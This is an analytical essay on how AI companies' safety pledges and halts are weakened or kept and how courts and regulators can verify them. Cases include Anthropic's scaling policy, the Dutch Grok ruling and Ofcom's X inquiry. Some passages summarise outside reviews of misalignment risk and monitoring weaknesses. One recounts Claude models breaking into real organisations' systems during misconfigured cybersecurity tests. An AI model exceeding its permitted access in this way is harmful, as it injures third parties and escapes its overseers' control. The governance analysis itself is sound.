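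Anthropic pledged to test a model for dangerous abilities each time the effective compute used in training (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. The tests were meant to give warning before the model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the next level's protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check for a false alarm. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

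Anthropic could get out of its commitments in two ways. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors, and Anthropic would publish any changes before acting on them. The company might also loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless AI development. Ordinary competition would not justify loosening them. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it could not let its own models pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

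Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about the British government's proposals, described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

Anthropic weakened the promise several times before dropping it. In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It also said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define each new level's tests in advance, and in May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders against whom it had to protect its model weights. Even so, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)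 still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved many of the stricter requirements, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing model weights, to its recommendations for the industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

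It kept several promises that did not depend on anyone else:

- It will maintain protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025.
- It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them.
- It will keep a channel for staff to report violations, and commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year.

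Anthropic also set itself public safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but said these were not hard commitments. The goals still have some value. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. In the second situation, Anthropic promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither situation covers a careless competitor close behind, when commercial pressure to continue is likely to be greatest.

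All of these promises bind Anthropic only in that it has made them publicly. The board can amend them after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was withdrawing the promise before competition had made it hard to keep.

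In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) also argued that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

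Anthropic's remaining reasons were that government action had been slow, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company might be unable to build some of the strongest protections on its own. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

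The argument about competition is serious, but it would justify abandoning almost any costly precaution that rivals do not take. The argument about unclear thresholds is more specific and reveals a weakness in any pledge that depends on the company's own tests. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI that represents only their views, pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive protections or a pause.

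### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic continued to revise the policy. According to the version history kept by Anthropic (2026), the company made these changes in the spring:

- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
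- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and changed when Anthropic had to publish extra analyses of individual models.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy was stricter because the company could no longer choose its reviewers alone. Version 3.3 changed the threshold from models that could "significantly help" a capable team create such weapons to models that could replace a scarce, world-leading specialist. Anthropic said this matched the threat better, but the change is harder to judge because it seems to raise the threshold.

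Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) revised the research threshold again. Under the revision, the threshold is not crossed if the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows, even if AI tools make that pace dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Crossing the threshold is one of the conditions that can require an outside review. A company that defines such a condition itself can change when its promise applies without withdrawing the promise. Anthropic did publish each of these changes, so outsiders could at least compare the texts.

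### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi was glad that Anthropic had admitted it would not keep its earlier commitments, but argued that people had relied on them and would now find it harder to trust any AI company's promises. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for having made the promise.

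Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were readier to consider stricter regulation. If he is right, the pledge had consequences that withdrawing it could not undo. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had hoped its voluntary rules would make similar legislation more likely. But he accepted that the 2023 text and many statements by staff had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and said this showed poor judgement.

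Thomas also recalled that staff had access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Four months later Anthropic published version 2.2, which still described the policy as a commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards. The early discussion doesn't establish that Anthropic had decided to change the policy, and the old policy did remain in force until 2026, but someone outside the company would have had only the published text to judge by.

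Williams and Freund were more forgiving, though they disliked the change at first because a pause would have been a credible warning to the world and a published report would attract less attention. They came to see it more favourably after comparing Anthropic's options, which were to keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for competitors, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the last. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

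In their view the pause commitment had always been conditional, because of that exception for competitors. This fits the 2024 version much better than the original. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself only the narrow emergency exception and expressly refused to treat its rivals' risky models as an excuse. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy, which is a better defence. That right is also why a regulator should not close a case in return for such a policy.

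### Withdrawing a pledge and resuming a practice

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise about its future conduct. It did not restart any practice it had stopped, and, as Williams and Freund noted, it left its existing protections in place. A court asking whether a halted practice had resumed would have found that none had, although the public had lost an assurance about the next model.

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model follows human intentions and values). No pledge required this halt. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic might extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. Amodei said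 the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Other accounts emphasised release rather than training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, tied the six weeks to the model's public release. He also quoted Amodei on two further restrictions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, likewise led with the pause in general release. To check whether Anthropic had kept to its halt, an outsider would first need to know which of these activities the halt covered.

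The episode counts against the most cynical reading of February's change, because it shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. thezvi had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a six-week delay is a weak test of that. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though this is little evidence of how much revenue the delay will cost.

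Anthropic alone decides when its progress is good enough to resume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a complete pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation to control its pace. One idea was to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would voluntarily try a 14-day wait, which is at most about a quarter as long as the one Amodei suggested for everyone.

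### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google's pledge lasted longer than Anthropic's. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that companies were competing globally for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

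Employees and campaigners could protest, as they had in 2018, but Google did not need anyone's consent to remove the list. The removal made it easier for the company to accept weapons work, but was not in itself evidence that it had accepted any.

OpenAI kept its safeguards but gave itself a way to lower them. On 15 April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. OpenAI decides whether these conditions are met. Outsiders would learn of an adjustment from the announcement and could only criticise it. Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier.

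Meta's case involved an actual practice, and outsiders had much more influence. In 2024 Meta told European users that it would begin training AI on their public posts on 26 June. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission also raised concerns. On 14 June Meta agreed to pause the plan. It announced on 14 April 2025 that it would go ahead, and began on 27 May, 11 months later than planned.

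By then the European Data Protection Board had issued its general opinion on AI models, which Meta cited in support. Meta had also given users clearer notices and a simpler opt-out form. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent ban, and the court refused on 23 May. The Irish regulator did not block the training but asked Meta to report on how well its safeguards were working.

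Meta's critics lost, but they got a court hearing and users got better ways to object. European privacy law already applied to Meta's training and gave regulators, campaigners and users ways to challenge it. Nobody could take Google to court merely for deleting its weapons pledge. This difference had little to do with how firmly either company had promised.

### A halt that has lasted

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers software meant to infer people's emotions from their faces, and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft cited privacy concerns, the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, and doubts about whether facial expressions reveal them in the same way across groups of people. It also withdrew tools that guessed attributes such as age and gender, but kept some of this technology for an app that describes the world to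 blind people.

Microsoft appears not to have put the emotion feature back on general sale. No authority had ordered the company to withdraw it, and customers had no obvious right to stop the company from bringing it back. But doing so became harder in Europe in February 2025, when the EU banned most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education.

Microsoft also had little reason to regret the halt, because the feature was a small part of a large business and the scientific objections remain. Anthropic would have lost far more money by pausing its main product while competitors continued.

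### How much these cases can prove

Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months, Google's lasted more than six and a half years, and Meta's pause lasted less than a year. These cases show that a developer's public promise is not always permanent. They can't be used to estimate how likely the next halt is to fail, because reversals are much more likely than lasting halts to make the news.

News coverage can make reversals seem more common than they are. Suppose companies halt 100 practices and later resume 10. If journalists report all 10 reversals but only 10 of the 90 halts that last, a reader may conclude that half of all halts fail, when only one in ten does. Scoring every company on the same set of promises, as researchers have done with the White House commitments, partly avoids this problem.

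The cases also don't show why one halt lasted and another did not. Microsoft's may have lasted because it removed a feature, which is harder to reverse than a written policy, because it had less to gain from going back, or because a law later banned some uses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all cited competition when they changed their policies, but a company may give that reason because it is easier to defend than lost revenue.

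The known cases can also leave out reversals. Anyone can compare two published versions of a policy, but people outside a company may never learn that it relaxed a filter for paying customers or in one country. Halts made through filters or settings are among the easiest to undo, and their reversals are probably the most likely to go unrecorded.

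## Who must prove the practice will not return, and how

People outside the company can test the product or ask for records to check whether a halt is still in place, or they can take the company's word. A court or regulator that wants to rely on a halt therefore has to decide who must produce the evidence and how much is enough. A Dutch judge had to decide this in March 2026, in the case about Grok undressing people in pictures.

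### Offlimits v. X.AI

In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), Judge E.A. Messer traced the dispute to a feature that let X users edit pictures on the platform with Grok, which Elon Musk announced around 29 December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that people used Grok to make about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited image generation to paying users on about 9 January and announced a wider restriction on 14 January. Two days later, The Guardian reported that it was still possible to turn photographs of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and to post the videos on X.

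On 4 February the Dutch group Offlimits wrote to the companies demanding that they stop. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reported that the group thought regulators were acting too slowly. The companies did not reply, and Offlimits served its lawsuit on 24 February.

On 6 March the companies' lawyers finally answered that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still allowed users to make intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. They said that xAI had strengthened its filters against sexual images of children on about 4 January, and that since at least 20 January it had also restricted images of real people in revealing clothes worldwide.

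The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its tests showed that the safeguards did not work, but gave no details, and the lawyers asked which account, tool and prompts it had used. After the meeting Offlimits tested Grok again by uploading a photograph of a real person. Grok produced a video of the person undressing without checking for consent. Offlimits sent examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

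The companies told the judge that they shared Offlimits' aims and had already taken effective measures. The judge found their explanation doubtful even before considering the video. The companies claimed that Grok could not produce sexual images of children, but also argued that a complete guarantee was technically impossible. Their safeguards covered Grok inside X and the chatbot on grok.com, but apparently not the Grok app.

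The companies had also repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok inside X refused them, but the judge did not think this removed the doubt. The companies admitted that they had never tested prompts that gave a child's age, because the law forbids it, so they had little basis for saying that such prompts could not work.

The judge also emphasized the timing, writing that Offlimits had made the video on the same day as the companies' denial. In the judgment's own chronology, the denial came three days earlier, in the letter of 6 March. The discrepancy matters little, because the companies still maintained the denial at the hearing.

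The judge found reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked, and concluded that this doubt made the matter urgent enough for an order. The companies had argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that xAI controls the image generator and is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them.

The orders differ slightly between the three defendants:

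- xAI must not generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also must not produce or distribute child sexual abuse material there.
- X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe, must not offer Grok on X while Grok breaks either ban.
- X Corp, the American company, must not offer Grok on X while Grok breaks the ban on undressing people.

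Each company must also explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. The penalty of €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million, applies to each separately, so together they could owe €30 million.

The judge thought a penalty was justified because the companies had acted only after a public outcry, ignored Offlimits' letter until well after Offlimits sued, and then denied a problem the facts showed. If they had made the images impossible to produce, as they claimed, they would pay nothing.

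That reasoning is sound if the companies' safeguards literally never fail, as they had told Offlimits. But they had also said that no safeguard is perfect, and the order burdens any company whose safeguards fail.

Offlimits (2026) argued that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the people in pictures live. xAI could in theory obey by identifying Dutch residents and protecting only them, but switching the function off for everyone would be much easier.

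The ruling was provisional, and a court that hears the whole case could decide differently. The title of Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026) indicates that the ruling came from the Dutch procedure for urgent cases, in which a judge decides what is plausible without a full trial. No appeal was publicly known by early December 2026, although the companies may have filed one.

The judge applied Dutch and European law, not the US voluntary cessation rule, and asked whether the practice had stopped rather than whether it would return. But the companies ended up with a similar task. Once Offlimits had given concrete grounds for doubt, they had to show that their measures worked. (Under *Fikre*, a US defendant that wants its case dismissed as moot has that task even if the plaintiff offers no such evidence.)

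In July 2026 Jess Asato, a British MP, asked the High Court in London to order xAI to adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" against sexualised images of her, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such an order would also apply if xAI later reversed a voluntary halt.

### When only the developer can see the evidence

Offlimits had an advantage because anyone with an account could test Grok. An outsider cannot test in the same way whether a company has stopped training on private messages, deleted every copy of a dataset or restricted how its own staff use a model. The company holds the records that a challenger would need to confirm a suspicion.

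The burden of proof affects what evidence a court will see, as well as who wins on a given set of evidence. If the challenger bears the burden, the developer does best by producing nothing, whereas a developer that bears it must produce evidence or lose. It makes sense to place the burden on the party that can easily produce the evidence, which after a halt is nearly always the developer.

However, a company may have an honest reason for secrecy. In November 2026 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the conclusions of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help rival developers. But METR's staff had seen the evidence, and a court could similarly let an independent expert inspect a developer's records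 in confidence.

The developer may also be wrong about its own product. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. The gap affected its protections against chemical and biological misuse, and the company had not noticed it earlier. A halt that relies on a filter can lapse in the same way without anyone deciding to end it, so a sincere statement from the chief executive is not enough proof.

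### When continuing is worth the cost

A court or regulator can weigh the risk of closing a case against the cost of keeping it open. It should continue if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the practice returns without anyone noticing in time, *H* is the harm it would then do, and *C* is the cost of continuing, to the authority and the company together. This assumes that continuing would prevent the harm. If it would prevent only half of the harm, the left side should be halved too.

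Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company resumes a practice after the case closes and, if it does, a one-in-three chance that nobody notices before the harm is done. Then *p*, the chance of both, is 10%. Suppose also that continuing the case costs $500,000.

Suppose a halted practice has a 10% chance of returning undetected, and continuing oversight would cost $500,000. A mild harm might come from a chatbot that steers customers towards subscriptions they do not need. If the undetected return of that practice would cost customers $2 million, the expected harm is $200,000, which is less than the cost of oversight, so the authority should close the case. A severe harm might come from a tool that digitally undresses thousands of people in pictures. If we value that harm at $100 million, the expected harm is $10 million, twenty times the cost of oversight.

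The break-even chance is *C* ÷ *H*, which is 25% for the mild harm and 0.5% for the severe one. In reality nobody knows that *p* is exactly 10%, and the evidence may fit a wide range. The party that bears the burden then has to show that the whole range lies on its side of the break-even point:

| Range of *p* that fits the evidence | Who bears the burden | Mild harm (break-even 25%) | Severe harm (break-even 0.5%) |
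|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 40% | Company | Continue | Continue |
| 5% to 40% | Challenger | Close | Continue |
| 0.1% to 2% | Company | Close | Continue |
| 0.1% to 2% | Challenger | Close | Close |

Who bears the burden of proof decides mild cases when the evidence is poor and severe cases when it is good. Otherwise it makes no difference. A company accused of something severe therefore needs much better evidence to end the case than one accused of something mild, even if the law puts the burden on its challenger.

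The usual legal standards fit this rule badly. If the challenger had to prove that an undetected return was more likely than not, an authority would close the severe case at a 40% chance, despite an expected harm of $40 million. If the company had to make it "absolutely clear" that the practice would not return, as in US mootness cases, an authority might keep the mild case open at a 5% chance, for an expected harm of only $100,000. US courts partly avoid the second mistake, because a plaintiff who survives a mootness challenge must still show a real danger that the practice will return to get an injunction.

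If the evidence were fixed, an official could use a best guess and would not need a burden of proof. With a best guess of 15%, for example, the expected harm in the mild case is $300,000 and the official should close it. But who bears the burden can change the evidence. Suppose the company would pay $200,000 of the cost of continuing, and an outside test costing $50,000 could show that the risk is small. The company has good reason to buy the test if it bears the burden, but if the challenger bears it, the company can save its money and hope that the evidence stays vague.

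The rule can also justify one kind of oversight but not another, because their costs differ. At a 10% chance of a restart, the mild harm does not justify a $500,000 case, but it would justify $50,000 of monitoring if the monitoring caught the restart in time. An authority could then drop its request for an order and still check on the company.

For catastrophic harms the rule is much less useful. If a practice could do $100 billion of harm, even a one-in-100,000 chance gives an expected harm of $1 million, so the authority would never close the case. Nobody can estimate chances that small with any confidence. It makes more sense to ask whether further work would reduce the risk, and to keep some cheap monitoring in place for as long as the company could resume the practice.

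### What a developer could show

The developer can start with a full account of what it changed. This should cover every product and country, the users affected, the date, and whether the company removed the feature or only filtered it. The company should also explain who inside it could reverse the change and how long that would take. Such an account is still only the company's word, but an outsider can check its details. In Amsterdam, one such detail, the missing app, helped undermine the companies' case.

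Outside testing can then show whether the change works. Testers should choose their own prompts, use ordinary accounts and try every route to the feature. A company that knows the prompts in advance can block them and leave similar ones working. There is no evidence that X or xAI did this, but their own check could not rule it out because they only repeated prompts that Offlimits had already used. They also reported the result for Grok inside X, which is one route to the feature. Testers also need to return unannounced, because a filter that works in March may not work in September. Only a body with legal permission could run tests involving material that is illegal to create.

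Logs record what users and models actually did, which a test cannot. They could reveal that a company had restored a feature for paying customers in one country. Their weakness is that somebody has to choose which logs to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's own search went wrong. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its Claude models' work and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July, in which the models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet.

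The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The fourth incident might have gone unnoticed if Anthropic had not been preparing for an outside review. A regulator that relies on logs should therefore help decide what the company searches, with protections for users' private conversations.

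A developer could also promise to notify the regulator before it resumes, say 30 days ahead. This would not make resumption less likely, but the regulator would be less likely to miss it. If the promise cut the chance of nobody noticing from one in three to one in ten, *p* in the example would fall from 10% to 3%. Continued oversight would still be justified for the severe harm, since the expected harm would be $3 million. The promise needs a penalty for breaking it, because a company planning a secret restart would not send the notice. It also does not catch accidental lapses, such as Anthropic's classifier gap, which the company did not know about.

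An audit can combine all of this. The auditor reads the company's account, runs tests, examines logs and gives an opinion. The audit's value depends on what the auditor can see and who can stop the auditor from publishing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outside check can achieve and where it falls short. METR had to judge the company's assurance using evidence that the company held, as a regulator does after a halt, though Anthropic was not claiming to have halted a practice.

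Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other dangers, the risk that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was low because it considered the models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive bad aims that it had failed to notice. It also expected its monitoring and other safeguards to limit much of the harm if something did go wrong.

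Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

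They had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That is a strong reason for a regulator to insist on seeing internal documents after a halt. METR's agreement also rested on the limits of the models' abilities, and an assurance of that kind will stop holding as models become more capable.

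Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the right to veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because the public cannot know how many other reviews have been blocked.

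Two other METR reviews similarly mixed agreement with criticism. In May, METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on that report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

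The burden of proof matters most when neither side can meet it. Given METR's findings, critics could not have proved that Anthropic's models were dangerous, and Anthropic could not have proved with its own report that they were safe, at least in May, even though METR thought the report's conclusion was correct.

Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check at all. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

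The objection about authority is the most serious. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that personal ties have not silenced it, though they may still have softened its judgement. But METR's integrity would not help if Anthropic ended its access. A court or regulator could fix this by making the auditor's access a condition of closing the case, and by choosing the auditor itself.

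Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an outsider can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can do little to verify a claim that a model is "safe". Many halts are easier to check, because the company can state exactly what users should no longer be able to do.

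### Can anyone prove a negative?

Companies can object that it is impossible to prove a practice will never return. A developer can show that a feature is off today, but it cannot prove that nobody will ever get around a filter or that no future manager will restore the feature. X and xAI made part of this argument when they told the Amsterdam judge that a complete guarantee was technically impossible.

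They were probably right about that, but they did not lose for failing to give one. They lost because they had claimed something close to it and a simple test cast doubt on the claim. They might have done better with a more modest claim they could support, such as the share of attempts their filters stopped and how quickly they fixed the rest.

Testers can quantify such a claim. If a filter lets through a fraction *f* of attempts, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *n* is large, this chance is 5% if *f* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So if 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the filter lets through no more than 1% of attempts.

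Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how many attempts users make. The estimate of 3 million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day. At that many attempts, a 1% failure rate would still produce 2,700 images a day. To bring the limit below three images a day, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without producing an image, which is feasible with automated testing. This calculation assumes that testers make the same kinds of attempts as real users. Determined users search for weak points, so the true failure rate could be higher.

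Tests of this kind cannot show what a company will decide next year, so the objection is right that evidence is not enough here. But the company can make a binding commitment instead, as Nike did with its covenant. The US rule also does not require certainty about the future.

The objection is stronger for a small developer. A large test or a full audit could cost it more than the feature ever earned, and it may have kept few logs before anyone complained. A regulator could accept a clear written account and a short series of tests if the harm is mild. If the harm is severe, the regulator could pay for the audit or accept an enforceable promise, so that the developer does not lose merely because it cannot afford the proof.

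## Whether stopping settles what was already done

Even if a developer proves that its halt will last, people may still want to know how the earlier harm happened, whether the company broke the law and who should pay. In US courts, a claim for damages survives a halt. Regulators often have more freedom than courts to continue a case, but they can also choose to stop, and Ofcom has done both in its investigation of X.

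### What Ofcom kept and what it dropped

Ofcom contacted X about the Grok images on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal case a week later. It wanted to establish whether X "has failed, or is failing" to meet its legal duties (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). X's restrictions of 14 January could not settle the case because it covered past failures, and adding a filter in January did not show that X had properly assessed the risk in December.

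The case originally covered two sets of duties. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it swiftly. Since July 2025, they have also had to assess risks to children and keep pornography away from them. Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information in the week after it opened the case, and sent more later.

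On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case by setting aside the child-protection duties. It had found that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes see pornography that X had placed behind an age check, but X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it.

| | Protecting children from pornography | Protecting people from illegal content |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected failure | Some unverified accounts could get past the age check | X may not have done enough about intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material |
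| Link to the Grok reports | No direct link | These reports prompted the case |
| What X changed | It fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it | It restricted Grok's image editing |
| Position in early December 2026 | Set aside without findings, but Ofcom may return to it | Open, with no provisional decision |

X's changes cannot fully explain why Ofcom dropped one part of its case and kept the other, because X had made changes in both. Ofcom also pointed out that the age-check fault arose only under specific conditions and had little to do with the reports about Grok, and it expected a narrower case to move faster. The part it kept concerned the images that had caused the public outcry, which people had made in large numbers before X restricted Grok.

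Ofcom could still have penalised X for the period before it fixed the age check. On 4 September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for not having age checks, even though its site was by then introducing them, and another £30,000 for not answering a demand for information. The two cases probably differ in degree, since X had age checks with a gap in them.

Ofcom was reasonable to set aside a small, corrected fault, but it did not publish how long the gap had lasted or how many children had got through it. Because it made no findings, it also has no established breach to count against X if the fault returns. Ofcom can revisit the matter if new information emerges, but people may have less reason to look for it after a fix.

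Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026 but had not published one by early December. Eleven months after opening the case, it was still gathering evidence to decide whether it had grounds to accuse X of a breach.

Even a full decision from Ofcom would leave out how the separate Grok service created illegal images. Ofcom could not investigate this because the Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. The Information Commissioner's investigation covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how people used it, but it concerns the handling of personal data.

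### What a new filter does not explain

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, after X announced its restrictions. It is acting under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still described the investigation as pending on 3 December, and the Commission appears to have published no preliminary findings.

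That is not unusually slow. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings on the same day in a separate case about scam advertisements, more than two and a half years after that case began. Meta can now reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

Vergnolle studied the risk reports that X must produce each year. None of the three X had published mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argued that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely related to it.

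X's later restrictions do not settle that argument. If a platform can leave a built-in chatbot out of its risk reports, it can make the same mistake with the next product. Vergnolle also cited press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, understaffing may be part of the cause, and a better image filter would not fix it. Only an investigator with access to company records can check this.

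### Character.AI and the children who had already used it

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional heroes, celebrities and other characters. In October 2025 its owner, Character Technologies, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 from 24 November. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors' policies, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

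Kentucky sued the company and its two founders on 8 January 2026. The state argued in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) that the halt was incomplete and that "the harm to children remains". Children could still use other features, including Stories, which the state said could depict explicit relationships and violence. They could also get back into open-ended chats by entering a false date of birth.

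Even if the company disproved all of this, Kentucky would still have a case about earlier conduct. The state alleges that the founders knew the product was not ready when they released it in September 2022, and that the company marketed it as harmless. Neither claim depends on what children could do after November 2025.

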